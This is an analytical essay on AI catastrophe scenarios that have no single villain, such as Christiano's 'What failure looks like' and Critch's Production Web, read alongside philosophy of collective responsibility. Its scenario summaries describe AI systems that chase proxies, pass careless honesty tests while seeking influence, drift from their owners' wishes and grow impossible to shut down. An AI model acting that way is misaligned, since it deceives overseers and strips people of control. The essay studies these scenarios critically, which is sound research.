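# Diffusion of responsibility and the problem of many hands in AI catastrophe stories without a villain

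## AI catastrophe stories without a villain, and the complaint against them

Accounts of how AI might ruin or end human civilisation come in two broad kinds. In the older and more familiar kind, a particular person, group or AI system causes the catastrophe. For example, an AI system deceives its makers and seizes power, a terrorist group uses a model to design a virus, or the head of a company uses a technical lead to become a dictator. The newer kind is the *agentless story*, in which no single human, organisation or AI system is the main cause. Firms automate because their rivals do, governments permit it because other governments do, and some years later humans have lost control of the institutions they live under.

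Researchers have written many AI catastrophe stories without a villain. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Critch (2021) told several in which humanity dies out, including the "Production Web", where automated companies trade with one another until people can no longer stop them. In *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, Bales (2025) described disinformation, unemployment, cyberattacks and other harms making one another worse until together they amount to a catastrophe. In *Catastrophe through Chaos*, Hobbhahn (2025) imagined several AI companies and two superpowers racing under time pressure, all behaving understandably, until one of many possible disasters happens. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) includes this type of story in its catalogue of risks as "gradual loss of control", which it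 classifies as unintentional and multi-agent, with no single agent or defining event behind it.

Critics suspect that these stories leave readers unable to say who could have acted, and so with less to demand of AI companies and governments. Defenders answer that the stories are accurate and direct attention to whoever can change the rules of the competition.

### Two stories, and who acts in them

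One of the earliest and most discussed AI catastrophe stories without a villain is *What failure looks like*, an essay by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2019). He argues that failure will probably not look like the stereotype of a malicious AI that surprises its creators and quickly overpowers everyone else. He assumes that AI spreads widely through the economy and that researchers have not solved *intent alignment*, the problem of getting an AI system to try to do what its makers want. He adds that if progress were very fast, he would expect a failure somewhat closer to the stereotype, with the trouble starting inside one laboratory.

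The first part of the essay is about measurement. Trial and error works well for goals that people can measure quickly. A campaigner can find out by experiment how to get Bob to vote for Alice, but Bob can't find out that way whether Alice would help build the society he wants. Machine learning is trial and error on a vast scale, so it makes easily measured goals even easier to pursue relative to the rest. Institutions then set their AI systems to pursue proxies, which stop tracking the things they stood for. Police forces first reduce complaints by policing better, and later by hiding failures and intimidating the people who complain. Corporations come to make their profits by manipulating customers and capturing regulators. For a while people notice and fix the proxies, but the work eventually becomes too complicated for them and they hand it to machines, which also pursue a proxy. People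 do get richer for a time, and there may be no moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong. Christiano calls this going out with a whimper.

The second part describes a sudden catastrophe. Training searches through huge numbers of *policies* (roughly, ways of deciding what to do) and keeps the ones that score well. A policy that seeks influence for itself will often score well, since doing the job properly is a good way to gain influence. Testing for honest behaviour does not reliably help, because a careless test rewards whatever seems honest. Influence-seeking systems therefore spread through the economy and behave usefully until society could no longer recover if many of them failed together. A war, natural disaster or cyberattack then sets off a cascade of failures, and the systems stop cooperating. Although machines turn on people in this part, it still counts as agentless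 under the definition above, because no single system leads the others and nobody meant to build any of them.

The actors are corporations, investors, law enforcement, legislators, "some states" and military leaders, with no company or country named. AI developers are nearly absent, partly because of how the sentences are worded. In the essay, "modern ML" refines policies and "ultimately deploys" them, though in any real case a firm does the deploying. Legislation "may be optimized" to look helpful, but the sentence doesn't specify who optimises it. Late in the essay, Christiano worries about what follows if "influence-seekers are routinely introduced by powerful ML", which again puts the technology where the developer would go. When people try to repair the damage on a large scale, they are working against the combined optimisation of millions of simple optimisers.

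His "we" also changes meaning without any signal to the reader. In "once we start searching over policies", it means the people who train AI systems, perhaps a few thousand of them. When "we" lose the ability to influence society's trajectory, it means everybody.

Still, some people in the essay know about the danger and make choices. Christiano expects a general understanding of the danger from influence-seeking systems, though not of its size, and he says that reducing it may be expensive. A few states do slow down, and then fall behind economically and militarily. In *Clarifying “What failure looks like”*, Clarke (2020) reexamined the first part of the essay to ask why the world would get stuck in such a condition. At least some people in his version know that it will end badly. A chief executive profits from the proxies and lobbies to keep them, and Clarke cites a real precedent in the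 $17 million that Facebook spent on lobbying the US government in 2019. A police chief sees that chasing the reported crime rate does harm, but also sees that stopping would hurt his career.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) presents a longer and more systematic story without a villain, and drops one of Christiano's assumptions. In its account, humanity may lose even if every AI system does exactly what its owner asked.

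"Gradual Disempowerment" argues that economies, cultures and states serve people tolerably well at present for two reasons. The first is that people deliberately control them by voting, striking, boycotting and choosing what to buy. The second, which the paper gives more weight, is that these systems cannot run without people. Consumer spending makes up around 70% of US GDP, and about 60% of GDP goes to pay for labour. States need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, any of whom can refuse. Once AI does the work more cheaply, these systems no longer need people. A government that lives on taxes from AI profits has little reason to look after its citizens, as is often true now of governments that live on oil revenue. People also cannot easily use one system to rescue another. If the state redistributes the gains from AI, households keep an income but depend on a state that no longer depends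 on them. The milder outcome is *relative disempowerment*, in which people may be wealthy but have a shrinking say in anything. In *absolute disempowerment*, they struggle to feed and house themselves in a booming economy.

The usual subjects of the sentences are incentives, pressures and misalignment. "Decision-makers at all levels" face pressures to reduce human involvement, according to the summary, and those who resist lose their place to those who do not. Developers and states appear in a short list of what is already happening. In that list, companies building AI "are incentivized to push against" some regulation for the sake of future profits, which stops short of saying that they push. The descriptions of states and past companies are more direct. States are said to compete, and past companies, such as those in the tobacco industry, to have "successfully lobbied" governments against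 the public interest. Forecasters have an innocent reason for writing this way about future firms, since nobody can name the chief executive of a firm that does not exist yet, but the AI companies in the list already exist.

Kulveit and colleagues also devote a section to remedies. They propose tracking how much influence people still have, requiring human oversight of critical decisions, restricting what AI systems may own, taxing AI revenue and building faster democratic processes. Most items in their list are noun phrases or begin with a word like "developing" or "requiring", so it is rarely clear whether a parliament, a company or a research group should carry them out. They expect the limits on AI influence to serve mostly as stopgaps, and say that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping the process. But they do not claim that disaster is inevitable, and they say in the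 conclusion that it is currently possible to intervene.

### Misuse, accident and structure

Much of the vocabulary for sorting such stories comes from *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019), an article on the legal and security website Lawfare. Zwetsloot and Dafoe observed that policy analysts at the time mostly divided the risks of AI into misuse and accident. *Misuse* covers people who use AI unethically, most clearly when they mean harm, as with a forged video or a drone turned into a bomb. *Accident* covers systems that behave in ways nobody intended, such as a self-driving car that misreads the road. Zwetsloot and Dafoe added *structure*, the environment of incentives and rivalries in which people build and use a technology, and which the technology also changes. One of their examples is the railways of 1914. On one reading of the origins of the First World War,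 interlocking timetables forced governments into fast, all-or-nothing decisions about mobilising, even though the trains worked as intended and nobody misused them.

The perspectives differ in their "what if" questions. An analyst of misuse asks what would have happened if the malicious person had lacked the motive or the means. An analyst of accidents asks what would have happened if the engineer had been more careful. Both questions single out one agent whose different behaviour would have made the harm much less likely. A structural analyst assumes that in many situations the risk would "basically be left unchanged" if any one agent behaved differently. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare this to an avalanche, where it can be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set it off. A *structural explanation* is one based on incentives, rules and relations between actors rather than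 on any one actor's decision.

The two authors complained that the other two perspectives cover only the last step before the harm, though the chain of causes is often much longer and offers more places to intervene. Where changing one agent achieves little, they recommended changing many together through domestic regulation and liability law, and through international agreements like the Montreal Protocol.

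Their main example shows how the perspectives overlap. In early 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the emergency brake off. They feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look worse than its competitors, and they wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing their unit. This is a good structural explanation, but it also identifies people who made decisions that contributed to the death.

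Clarke and Whittlestone, in *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, discussed the same case and described it as partly an accident. A reader objected that engineers who disable a brake would almost certainly realise that the car will be less safe, so they had chosen looks over safety. Clarke largely agreed. The comments under the piece also include a finer scale, taken from law, that runs from intent, through knowing that a side effect will happen and recklessness about one that might, to negligence and finally to an accident that nobody could have been expected to foresee. "Structural" does not appear on that scale because it concerns a different question. Clarke and Whittlestone make a similar point when they call structure a perspective that one can take on any risk, rather than a category of risks, so it makes little sense to ask what share of AI risk is structural. They do allow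 that some stories depend almost entirely on structure. One of their examples is the first part of Christiano's essay, in which competent people without ill will hand over control because that is the only way to stay competitive.

### Blame, duty and accountability

"Responsible" has several meanings, and an ordinary accident can illustrate the ones that matter here. Suppose the light on the stairs of a block of flats has been out for a month, and a visitor falls in the dark and breaks her wrist.

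The caretaker knew about the light and kept putting off the repair. He has *backward-looking responsibility*, which is answerability, blame or liability for what somebody has done or failed to do. The stairs are still dark, and the residents who own the building have to get the light working before somebody else falls. They have *forward-looking responsibility*, a duty to prevent or repair a harm whether or not one is to blame for it. A couple who moved in the day after the accident share this duty, although they are not to blame. The caretaker also has to report to a residents' meeting, which can question and dismiss him. This is *accountability*, an arrangement by which an actor must explain its conduct to others who can impose consequences.

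Any of these can exist without the others. If the residents never hold a meeting, the caretaker is just as much to blame but accountable to nobody. Dismissing him doesn't fix the light, even if it satisfies the residents.

### The complaint as an argument

Some recent criticism of agentless stories is about realism. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios show a society sliding to catastrophe "without meaningful opposition", when history suggests that people would organise and fight back. The complaint about responsibility is a separate one. It could hold even if every event in the stories were plausible. Set out in premises, with what would count against each, it goes like this:

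1. Agentless stories explain catastrophe by a process, not by decisions. Against this would count passages in the stories that trace the outcome to particular decisions by recognisable actors.
2. Readers who accept such an explanation conclude that nobody could have prevented the catastrophe, or that nobody is to blame for it. Against this would count evidence that these readers blame developers and states, and ask of them, as much as other readers do.
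3. In the events described, some developers and states could have acted and knew enough to do so. Against this would count a demonstration that restraint by any of them would have changed nothing, or that none of them could have seen the harm coming.
4. Accountability needs an identified party who could have acted. Against this would count a working arrangement that makes actors answer for a shared harm without first finding one who could have averted it.

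So agentless stories weaken claims on developers and states that are in fact warranted.

A "claim" here is anything that others may rightly demand of a company or a government, such as an explanation for releasing a model, compensation, a halt to a training run, or a law. The premises need different kinds of evidence. Anyone can check the premise about explanation by reading the stories. The premise about readers is psychological, so testing it takes experiments or at least surveys. The premise about accountability is partly philosophical and partly legal. It is narrower than it may look, because it does not cover forward-looking duties, which by definition do not depend on finding a culprit.

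The claims are warranted only if some actors knew enough and could have acted. Otherwise, the stories leave out nobody who ought to be in them. Some of the material for testing this premise comes from the stories themselves. In Hobbhahn's version, the leaders of every AI company understand their incentives very well. They know they are racing, and they have no clear plan for controlling the most powerful systems they are about to build. Afterwards everyone blames someone else, saying things like "my hands were bound because the other country was racing". Hobbhahn reports these excuses as part of the disaster and attributes them to a mixture of real incentives, high pressure, uncertainty and motivated reasoning, but he does not say how much each contributed.

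## What it means to blame a process instead of an agent

The first premise of the complaint is that agentless stories explain catastrophe by a process and not by decisions. Support for this should be easiest to find in the stories in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. Critch names and defines the process, then rewrites one story several times to show that it hardly matters who does what. If even these stories leave room for decisions, the premise is doubtful.

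### A group walking to a restaurant

Critch defines a *robust agent-agnostic process*, or RAAP, as a process that robustly tends to play out regardless of which agents carry out its steps. His example is a group of people walking to a restaurant. The walk is *robust* because if one walker gets distracted and wanders off, the rest keep going and he hurries to catch up. It is also *agent-agnostic*. The people at the front choose the route and the others follow, but different people can take the lead several times along the way without changing where the group eats.

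Critch concludes from this that talking the whole group out of going to the restaurant may be easier than keeping one friend away, since a friend who stayed away alone would have to break with everyone else. He thinks something similar may be true of AI. Aligning or shutting down one AI system or one company may not avert the disaster, and may even be harder than changing how society as a whole is arranged.

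Both properties have limits. Robustness in the example covers the temporary loss of one walker but not half the group deciding to go home, and Critch's advice about the friend assumes that the group can change its mind. Agent-agnosticism is a matter of degree (he writes "somewhat agnostic"), and it concerns who fills a role, which can still come with duties. Critch notes that people at the front tend to take more responsibility for knowing and choosing the path. Although somebody else could easily have been in front, the others will complain to the woman who was there if she leads them into a bog.

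### The Production Web and its versions

The Production Web begins when AI researchers publish an algorithm that combines language processing with planning. Competing technology companies use it to build "management assistants", which analyse a company's cash flow, communications and personal relationships and recommend more profitable decisions. Managers discover they can let the software run their staff directly. It spreads through nearly every industry and replaces managers at various levels, sometimes including the chief executive. Companies that don't adopt it begin to fall behind.

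The most automated companies make deals faster and more inventively than the rest, and they come to trade mostly with one another. Companies in materials, property, construction and utilities join with a new kind of manufacturer whose robots can build almost anything. Together they need nothing from companies outside the group. One of them develops an assistant that can do software engineering, including upgrades to the management software. Within a few years software and robots have replaced nearly all the human workers, who leave with very generous retirement packages.

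Each company now pursues something like maximum production in its industry, but its real objective is encoded in a large, opaque set of parameters that somebody tuned during the early boom (Critch doesn't specify who). Goods become very cheap. Banks run by humans are too slow for the web, so the companies switch to purely digital currencies, and regulators lose the paper trail needed for audits. Worried board members can't tell whether the companies are serving people or merely appeasing them, and the cheap goods make it hard to prove harm in court. By the time everyone agrees that the companies' objectives are incompatible with human survival, nobody can shut down the facilities, which are well defended and supply people's basic needs. Farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which machines can do without, gradually run out.

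That is version 1a. In version 1b, engineers automate their jobs before managers do, and the assistant that arrives later takes over management. In version 1c, management is automated first again, but the banks keep up by automating themselves, and governments resist more. The governments demand regular reports on what the companies spend and how it will benefit society. Some countries then relax their rules to attract the companies, and their economies boom. Stricter countries either follow or lose importance. When citizens ask for a shutdown, governments find that it would require a civil war.

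Critch also tells a faster version, 1d, which fits into a few years what the others spread over a longer period. A fictional company called CoinMart wants people to use its new digital currency, so it releases free software for building automated organisations that negotiate deals in the currency. By day 150 these organisations have arrangements with almost every major company. They later give away houses, cars and yachts, partly to discourage homeowners from supporting regulation.

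In every version, automation increases, human control shrinks and humans eventually die out. For Critch, it doesn't matter how or when banks and governments fall behind the companies, as long as they do. He makes the same point about war. Two countries promise total retaliation if attacked and build systems to detect an attack. In one version the systems retaliate automatically, and in the other they alert human officers who have orders to retaliate. In both, a malfunction kills everyone. Critch accepts that one could call this an accident, but adds that the policy of deterring threats with threats is an essential part of the cause.

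The versions show what a RAAP would be, but they are weak evidence that the economy is one. Critch wrote all of them and varied only details he believes are unimportant. In no version do the largest economies all keep strict rules at the same time, or the researchers keep the algorithm to themselves, so readers can't tell from the set whether those changes would matter. Critch suggests that readers who find the stories easy to imagine probably do so because the background market forces seem realistic. One commenter doubted that they were, because he thought the scenarios assumed that a large part of the economy always makes the most efficient change available, whereas in reality big firms can stay inefficient for a long time and customers can rebel.

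These stories also contain many decisions. Researchers publish, software companies sell, boards buy and countries relax their rules. Version 1d even comes close to having a culprit, since CoinMart releases the software to raise the value of its own currency.

### What keeps the process on course

Critch reasons that a robust process probably has a *control loop* behind it, a mechanism that detects departures from a course and corrects them. A thermostat is a simple example. Whichever window somebody opens, the room gets colder, and the thermostat turns up the heating until the temperature recovers.

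In the Production Web, competition returns the economy to automation when a company resists it. If one company keeps its human managers, its decisions take longer and cost more, so customers and suppliers gradually move to faster rivals. The company then either buys the software or shrinks until its choice no longer matters. Competition has this effect whether managers or engineers lose their jobs first, which is why versions 1a and 1b have the same outcome.

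Critch wants readers to use the loop, not to treat it as an agent with aims of its own. Somebody who has found the loop can predict that machines will replace people without predicting which people go first, and may be able to intervene at that point. He also thinks that some RAAPs are good. One example is a proposal to have organisations compete at finding regulatory solutions to AI risks. Another is the routines of *high-reliability organisations*, the sociologists' term for organisations, such as air traffic control centres, that manage dangerous work with very few disasters. These routines work largely regardless of who is on shift.

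However, a thermostat is a single device, while "competitive pressure" is shorthand for what many people do. Customers switch to a cheaper supplier, investors move their money, boards copy their rivals and ministers relax a rule. Most of these people have very little influence and no idea where things are heading. But the loop consists of their choices, so explaining an outcome by the loop still means explaining it by those choices, grouped under one name.

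### Two explanations of the same disaster

Critch offers two causal attributions for the Production Web. The *agent-focused* attribution is that the combined behaviour of numerous agents destroyed humanity, with each playing a significant role but none primarily responsible. The *agent-agnostic* attribution is that pressure to increase production led to processes that gradually excluded humans, first from control of the world and then from existence. He writes that the two are compatible, like chemical and biological descriptions of the same human body.

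Blaming agents suggests a different remedy from blaming the process. Someone who focuses on agents would try to make sure they all strongly prefer to avoid human marginalisation and extinction. Someone who focuses on the process would try to reduce the pressure to a tolerable level and introduce more cooperative ways of interacting. Critch regards both remedies as valuable and "arguably necessary". He admits that nobody has yet worked out what level of pressure would be tolerable in any given industry.

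The first premise therefore misdescribes what Critch believes, because he attributes the catastrophe to both a process and the behaviour of agents. A critic might fairly reply that the agent-focused attribution isn't much better, since it treats the company that sold the management software, the manager who installed it and the minister who relaxed the rules alike, as "agents" with a "significant role". But a more detailed story could distinguish their roles without giving up the process.

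Philosophers of social science have a way to explain how both attributions can be true. *In Defense of Explanatory Ecumenism* (Jackson and Pettit 1992) questions the common assumption that, other things being equal, a more fine-grained explanation is always better. One of its main ideas is the *program explanation*, usually illustrated by a sealed flask of water that cracks when the water boils. At the finest level, the flask cracked because one molecule hit the glass hard enough to break a bond, and the crack spread from there. But it also cracked because the water was boiling. The boiling made it almost certain that some molecule would strike hard enough, without itself striking the glass, much as a computer program ensures that a result will appear although the circuits do the physical work.

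The two explanations give different information, and neither makes the other false or redundant. The molecule explains how this crack came about, while the boiling explains why removing that molecule would not have saved the flask, since another would soon have done the same. Similarly, a board's decision to dismiss its last human manager in March explains how one company became fully automated, while the competition explains why the industry would probably have gone the same way even if that board had refused.

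Jackson and Pettit hoped the idea would show how the social sciences can have a legitimate place alongside physics, but *A modest proposal for interpreting structural explanations* (1998) includes the criticism that it does not treat that problem in any importantly new way. One can reasonably doubt, for instance, whether boiling causes anything beyond what the molecules do. The argument about blame doesn't depend on settling this, because if competition has no causal power of its own, the people who compete must have all of it, and they would be harder to leave out of the account.

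The analogy fails when it comes to responsibility because board members, unlike molecules in a flask, can understand what is about to happen, warn one another and refuse to take part. A program explanation therefore still involves the actors, but it doesn't establish whether they are to blame, which also depends on what they knew and what they would have lost by refusing. The higher-level cause has a human history too, since competition between companies depends on property law, antitrust law, trade agreements and much else that legislatures can alter.

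### Three claims about what could have been different

People who read a story like the Production Web may come away thinking that the outcome was inevitable. They could mean any of these:

- No single actor's restraint would have changed the outcome.
- No group's restraint would have changed it.
- Nobody could have changed the rules under which the actors competed.

Blaming a process can mean that no single actor could have prevented the catastrophe, or that nobody could have changed the rules even by acting together. These claims are easy to confuse, but they have very different consequences for responsibility. Developers and states may still have a duty to act together if only the first is true, but if the second is also true, there was nothing anyone could have been asked to do.

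The Production Web supports the claim about single actors. In it, companies that don't automate and countries that regulate strictly fall behind, and others take their place. Critch wrote this into the story and didn't show that real markets work this way. He also doesn't discuss whether one actor's restraint might have delayed the disaster, which could have helped a great deal if others had used the time.

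The claim about groups does not follow. Suppose an industry has ten companies, and the production web becomes unstoppable once seven of them have fully automated. If all ten are automating, one, two or three companies cannot prevent this by holding back, but any four can, because only six would be left. The control loop makes this harder in practice, since each of the four would lose business while it waited for the others. They would need a way to bind themselves, such as an enforceable contract or a law. Agreeing on one would be difficult, but companies and countries do sometimes reach agreements.

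Other parts of Critch's post and his comments on it also count against the claim about groups. In the restaurant example, persuading the whole group is sometimes the easy option. In the comments he calls the catastrophe a "bargaining failure", and wishes he had used the phrase more often in the stories. The phrase implies that a bargain was possible. Another commenter argued that it would need surprisingly few parties. At the time, the United States, its NATO allies and Japan produced more than $40 trillion of a world economy of over $130 trillion, China produced more than $14 trillion, and the computing industries were even more concentrated. He thought a handful of governments could force a slowdown if they understood that the alternative was their own death, though he allowed that the US and China might knowingly take enormous risks anyway. Critch was less confident. He saw at least a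 10% chance that a race to the bottom between two or more cultures would end in involuntary human extinction this century.

The claim that no group could have stopped the process also depends on timing. It is close to true near the end of versions 1a and 1c, because the facilities are too well defended or a shutdown would mean civil war. But nothing in the story shows that it is true early on, when a few technology companies are selling management software to ordinary firms with human directors.

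Critch rejects the claim about rules. He describes avoiding unsafe RAAPs as a problem of *mechanism design*, the branch of economics concerned with writing rules under which people who pursue their own interests produce a good result. In a familiar example, the highest bidder in an auction pays only the second-highest bid, so nobody gains by bidding less than the object is worth to them. Treating the problem this way assumes that the rules can be changed. Critch also says he believes the problems in his stories are tractable, although he doesn't expect to convince readers of this in that post and makes little attempt to. When he explained his 10% figure, he added that it had fallen over the previous three years, partly because governments were pressing to regulate the technology industry. He therefore believed that government action was already making a difference.

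He is much less clear about who should change the rules. He wrote the post for AI researchers and institutions concerned with existential risk, and he mainly asks for more research on systems with many interacting agents. He makes few demands of particular companies or ministries.

### Christiano's objection and Critch's reply

Christiano, whose own "whimper" scenario involves a similar loss of control, raised a different problem in the comments under the post. He didn't see how the Production Web could happen unless the AI systems were failing their owners. A company whose AI systems faithfully served its shareholders would also automate, trade with other automated companies and produce efficiently. But at some point it would hand the proceeds to the shareholders, who presumably want food and oxygen. He asked why a faithful automated chief executive wouldn't tell the board where things were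 heading.

Christiano also doubted that competition would punish such a company much, because keeping people alive and comfortable costs little compared with what an automated economy could produce. Suppose that the average owner reinvests 99% of income and a more generous one reinvests 95%. By the time the economy has grown ten-thousandfold, he estimated, the generous owner's share will have fallen by about half, but that owner will still be far richer than before. If wealth grows in proportion to the rate of reinvestment, the loss of share is closer to a third, which helps his argument.

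Critch answered that alignment comes in degrees and that small shortfalls compound. The number 0.9999 is very close to 1, but multiplied by itself a million times it is practically zero. He then described how a company might drift. At first, its automated chief executive meets the board regularly to check that it is still doing what the directors want. The directors come to find these meetings slow and bureaucratic, and tell it to go ahead without them. It may warn them that its decisions will match their wishes less well, but they insist. Every board wishes the others would stop doing this, but they fail to reach a deal, and Critch mentions antitrust law as one obstacle.

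Christiano saw a textbook case of misalignment in a system that keeps its owners happy from day to day while drifting ever further from what they really want. He still thought the best remedy was to make individual AI systems reliable, while Critch still thought additional researchers would do more good by working on cooperation between companies and countries. Critch agreed with another commenter that the story needs both failures, and that it would stop being plausible if people largely fixed either one.

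Decisions play a larger part in this exchange than in the original story, whether Christiano or Critch is right. If Christiano is right, the catastrophe requires AI systems that don't do what their owners want, and some companies built and sold those systems. If Critch is right, directors dropped a safeguard to keep up with their rivals, perhaps after a warning from their own software. In the published story, the directors are just "concerned and overwhelmed". Critch didn't describe them making a choice until Christiano pressed him on how the process would work inside a company, and the justification he gave them was that the other boards were doing the same.

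## The problem of many hands and the diffusion of responsibility

In Critch's account of how a company might drift, each board stops supervising its automated chief executive because the other boards are doing the same. Directors, programmers, investors and ministers all contribute to the catastrophe in different ways, mostly without meeting. The question of who should answer for such a result is much older than AI. Political theorists asked it about governments, while psychologists separately studied why people in a group so often leave others to act.

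### Judging people one at a time

Political theorists face what Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, called the *problem of many hands*. So many officials contribute in so many ways to what a government does that it is "difficult even in principle to identify who is morally responsible" for the result. People usually blame whoever is at the top or everyone together, and Thompson thought both responses distort the idea of responsibility.

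Blaming the person at the top identifies someone to hold responsible. But a minister does not control everything that thousands of subordinates do, so the blame may fall on somebody who couldn't have prevented the harm. Leaders also accept this kind of blame rather easily. *Responsibility for Failures of Government* (Thompson, 2014) describes a familiar ritual in which a leader "takes responsibility" and suffers few consequences, and the search for others who were responsible often ends.

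If everyone is equally to blame, an official who argued against a policy for months gets the same verdict as the one who drafted it. Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, adds that this weakens the incentive to behave well, because sanctions work better when people can connect them to their own actions. He doesn't object to fining or condemning an organisation, but he objects to stopping there, since its members still suffer the consequences and particular officials still have to carry out any reforms. Christiano's essay comes close to this kind of collective blame when its "we" widens from the people who train AI systems to everybody.

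Thompson would rather judge people one at a time, by two criteria. The *causal* criterion is met if something the person did, or failed to do, was a cause of the outcome, even if it was not the only cause or the most important one. The *volitional* criterion is whether the person could have done otherwise, and in particular whether they acted in ignorance or under compulsion. The causal criterion is only a threshold, but the volitional one allows for degrees, so one official can be more responsible than another.

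In the Production Web, a director who cancels the supervisory meetings after the software has warned her is one cause of what follows, and she can't claim ignorance. A clerk who files the company's invoices also contributes slightly, but doesn't know where things are heading. The two criteria distinguish the director from the clerk, while a verdict on "the company" would not.

How one describes the outcome also matters. An investigator could well find out who stopped the meetings at a particular company, but has no hope of finding the person who caused human extinction. Thompson similarly says that after an oil spill, it may be impossible to name anyone who caused the environmental damage as a whole but possible to name the people who skipped the usual precautions on the well. Braham and van Hees (2009) argue in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility* that philosophers have generally been too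 quick to conclude that individual responsibility must be insufficient when many people act.

Thompson admits that his method has a limit. Even after investigators have blamed each person as much as he or she deserves, the harm may be much larger than all the individual faults added together. His answer is to appoint overseers who watch for an organisation's structural defects and correct them or recommend corrections. If they neglect this, everybody will know to blame them next time. He notes the irony of solving a problem of many hands by adding more hands. The bigger obstacle in the AI stories is that, although a legislature can appoint overseers for a government department, no institution has comparable authority over all the AI companies and governments in a race.

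### A responsible group without a responsible member

Van de Poel, Nihlén Fahlquist and colleagues (2011), in *The Problem of Many Hands*, use climate change as their example and define the problem as a gap in the distribution of responsibility. They later expanded the idea into a book. *Moral Responsibility and the Problem of Many Hands*, a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, quotes the book's version of the definition: the collective "can reasonably be held morally responsible for an outcome", while none of the individuals in it can. This definition is narrower than Thompson's, which covers cases where several people are to blame and outsiders can't sort out which, because it applies only when no individual is to blame.

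On van de Poel's account, it is fitting to blame an individual only if all of the following conditions hold:

- **Capacity:** the person is able to act responsibly, as a small child is not.
- **Causation:** something the person did or omitted contributed to the harm.
- **Knowledge:** the person knew what would happen, or should have known.
- **Freedom:** nobody forced the person to do it.
- **Wrongdoing:** the person did something wrong, or failed to prevent something wrong.

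A responsibility gap can open because different people fail different conditions for responsibility. TU Delft's *The Problem of Many Hands* gives a teaching example about a new fire-resistant material that becomes carcinogenic in certain circumstances. A researcher studied its atomic properties in a laboratory, a designer made a firefighters' outfit from it, the director of the fire brigade hired the designer, and a cleaner washes the outfits. Suppose the researcher knew that the material becomes dangerous in contact with a particular detergent, but didn't know anyone would wear it. The cleaner knew which detergent the brigade used, but nothing about chemistry. The designer and the director relied on the normal safety tests, which the material passed. None of the four knew enough to be at fault, although together they had all the information they needed to prevent the harm.

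This only leaves a gap if it makes sense to hold the four of them responsible as a group. That is easy to accept for a company or a ministry, which has procedures for pooling what its members know. Rival AI companies have no such procedures and don't share an aim. Van de Poel and his co-authors have a category for groups like this, *occasional collections*, whose members have no common aim but whom one could still reasonably expect to organise themselves to avoid harm or do good. Critics and defenders of agentless stories disagree mainly about whether it is reasonable to expect this of AI companies.

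*What in the World Is Collective Responsibility?* argues against assigning responsibility to unorganised groups at all. Suppose several strangers fail to join forces to prevent some harm. If one of them tried to get the others to cooperate and they ignored her, the paper excludes her from the group at fault. That group then consists only of people who are individually to blame for not doing their part, so the group bears no responsibility beyond theirs. If this is right, van de Poel's gap can't arise among rival companies that have no organisation in common, because either some of them are to blame or the disaster is nobody's fault.

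### Hidden, divided and missing responsibility

When everyone involved in a disaster blames someone else, an outsider can't easily tell whether the culprits are hidden, responsibility is divided, or nobody is responsible.

In the simplest case, the culprits exist but nobody can identify them. Suppose a board of five votes by secret ballot, three to two, to sell a product that its engineers have called dangerous. Each of the three who voted in favour is responsible, since the sale would have failed if any one of them had voted against it. An outsider knows only that each director has a 60% chance of being one of the three. Publishing the votes would supply the missing evidence. Van Hees, in *Moral Responsibility and Mechanism Design*, treats this as a separate problem, in which who is responsible is already settled and the task is to design a procedure that reveals the truth when evidence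 is hard to obtain. An open ballot would help much less if responsibility were divided or if nobody were responsible.

In *Voids or Fragmentation*, Braham and van Hees (2018) use the term *fragmentation* for divided responsibility, where several people are responsible for different features of an outcome. Their example is an economics department choosing between Ben and Alice, who work on social choice theory, and Charlie, an econometrician. In the smallest version, three committee members each vote for a different candidate, and the chairman breaks the tie in favour of his own choice, Ben. The member who voted for Alice is partly responsible for the department hiring a social choice theorist, because her vote helped to keep Charlie out and she could have voted for him. She isn't responsible for the department hiring a man, since she voted for the only woman. The member who voted for Charlie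 is responsible for the hiring of a man but not of a theorist. Only the chairman is responsible for every feature of the result.

This relies on Braham and van Hees's test of responsibility, which requires that a person be capable of planning and of telling right from wrong, that their action contributed causally to the outcome, and that they had a reasonable alternative that was less likely to contribute to it. An action counts as a contribution if it was a necessary part of some set of actions that was enough to bring the outcome about. A person can meet these conditions even if they couldn't have prevented the outcome.

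If nobody passes this test for some feature of an outcome, there is a *responsibility void*. For example, two friends agree to meet but forget to settle whether at Grand Central Station or at Café Central. Each thinks the other is equally likely to go to either place, and they miss each other because they choose differently. Both choices contributed to the failure, but neither friend had a better option, since each place carried a 50% chance of missing the other. If one of them had known that the other goes to the café seven times out of ten and still chosen the station, she would be responsible, because her choice would have raised the chance of missing him from 30% to 70%.

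Braham and van Hees also discuss voids that depend on what people are permitted to do or on what they believe. An example of the first kind comes from the philosopher Philip Pettit's work on committees that vote on several linked questions. Suppose a candidate should get a permanent post only if he is good at research, teaching and administration. Each of three committee members thinks he fails on exactly one of these, and each picks a different one. He therefore passes every vote by two to one and gets the post, even though all three members think he shouldn't have it. Pettit concludes that none of them is responsible. Braham and van Hees reply that any of them could have voted against him on all three questions, so there is a void only if morality forbids voting against one's honest opinion. They call this a *normative void*.

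An *epistemic void* occurs when each person has a false but justified belief that rules out the possibility of contributing to the harm. The invented industry of ten companies, where the production web becomes unstoppable once seven have fully automated, can serve as an example if each company counts as one person. If all ten automate, each company's automation is necessary to some group of seven that is large enough to make the web unstoppable, and each would have contributed nothing by staying out. As long as staying out was a reasonable option, all ten are responsible and there is no void. But if every company had good reason to believe that at most five others would automate, each would have thought that its own decision could not matter, because the total would be at most six. None of them would then be responsible for what followed.

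This second version is hard to find in the agentless stories. Hobbhahn's company leaders know they are racing, and Critch's boards can see one another giving up their meetings. So the fact that no single actor could have stopped the process doesn't show that nobody was responsible, at least on this test.

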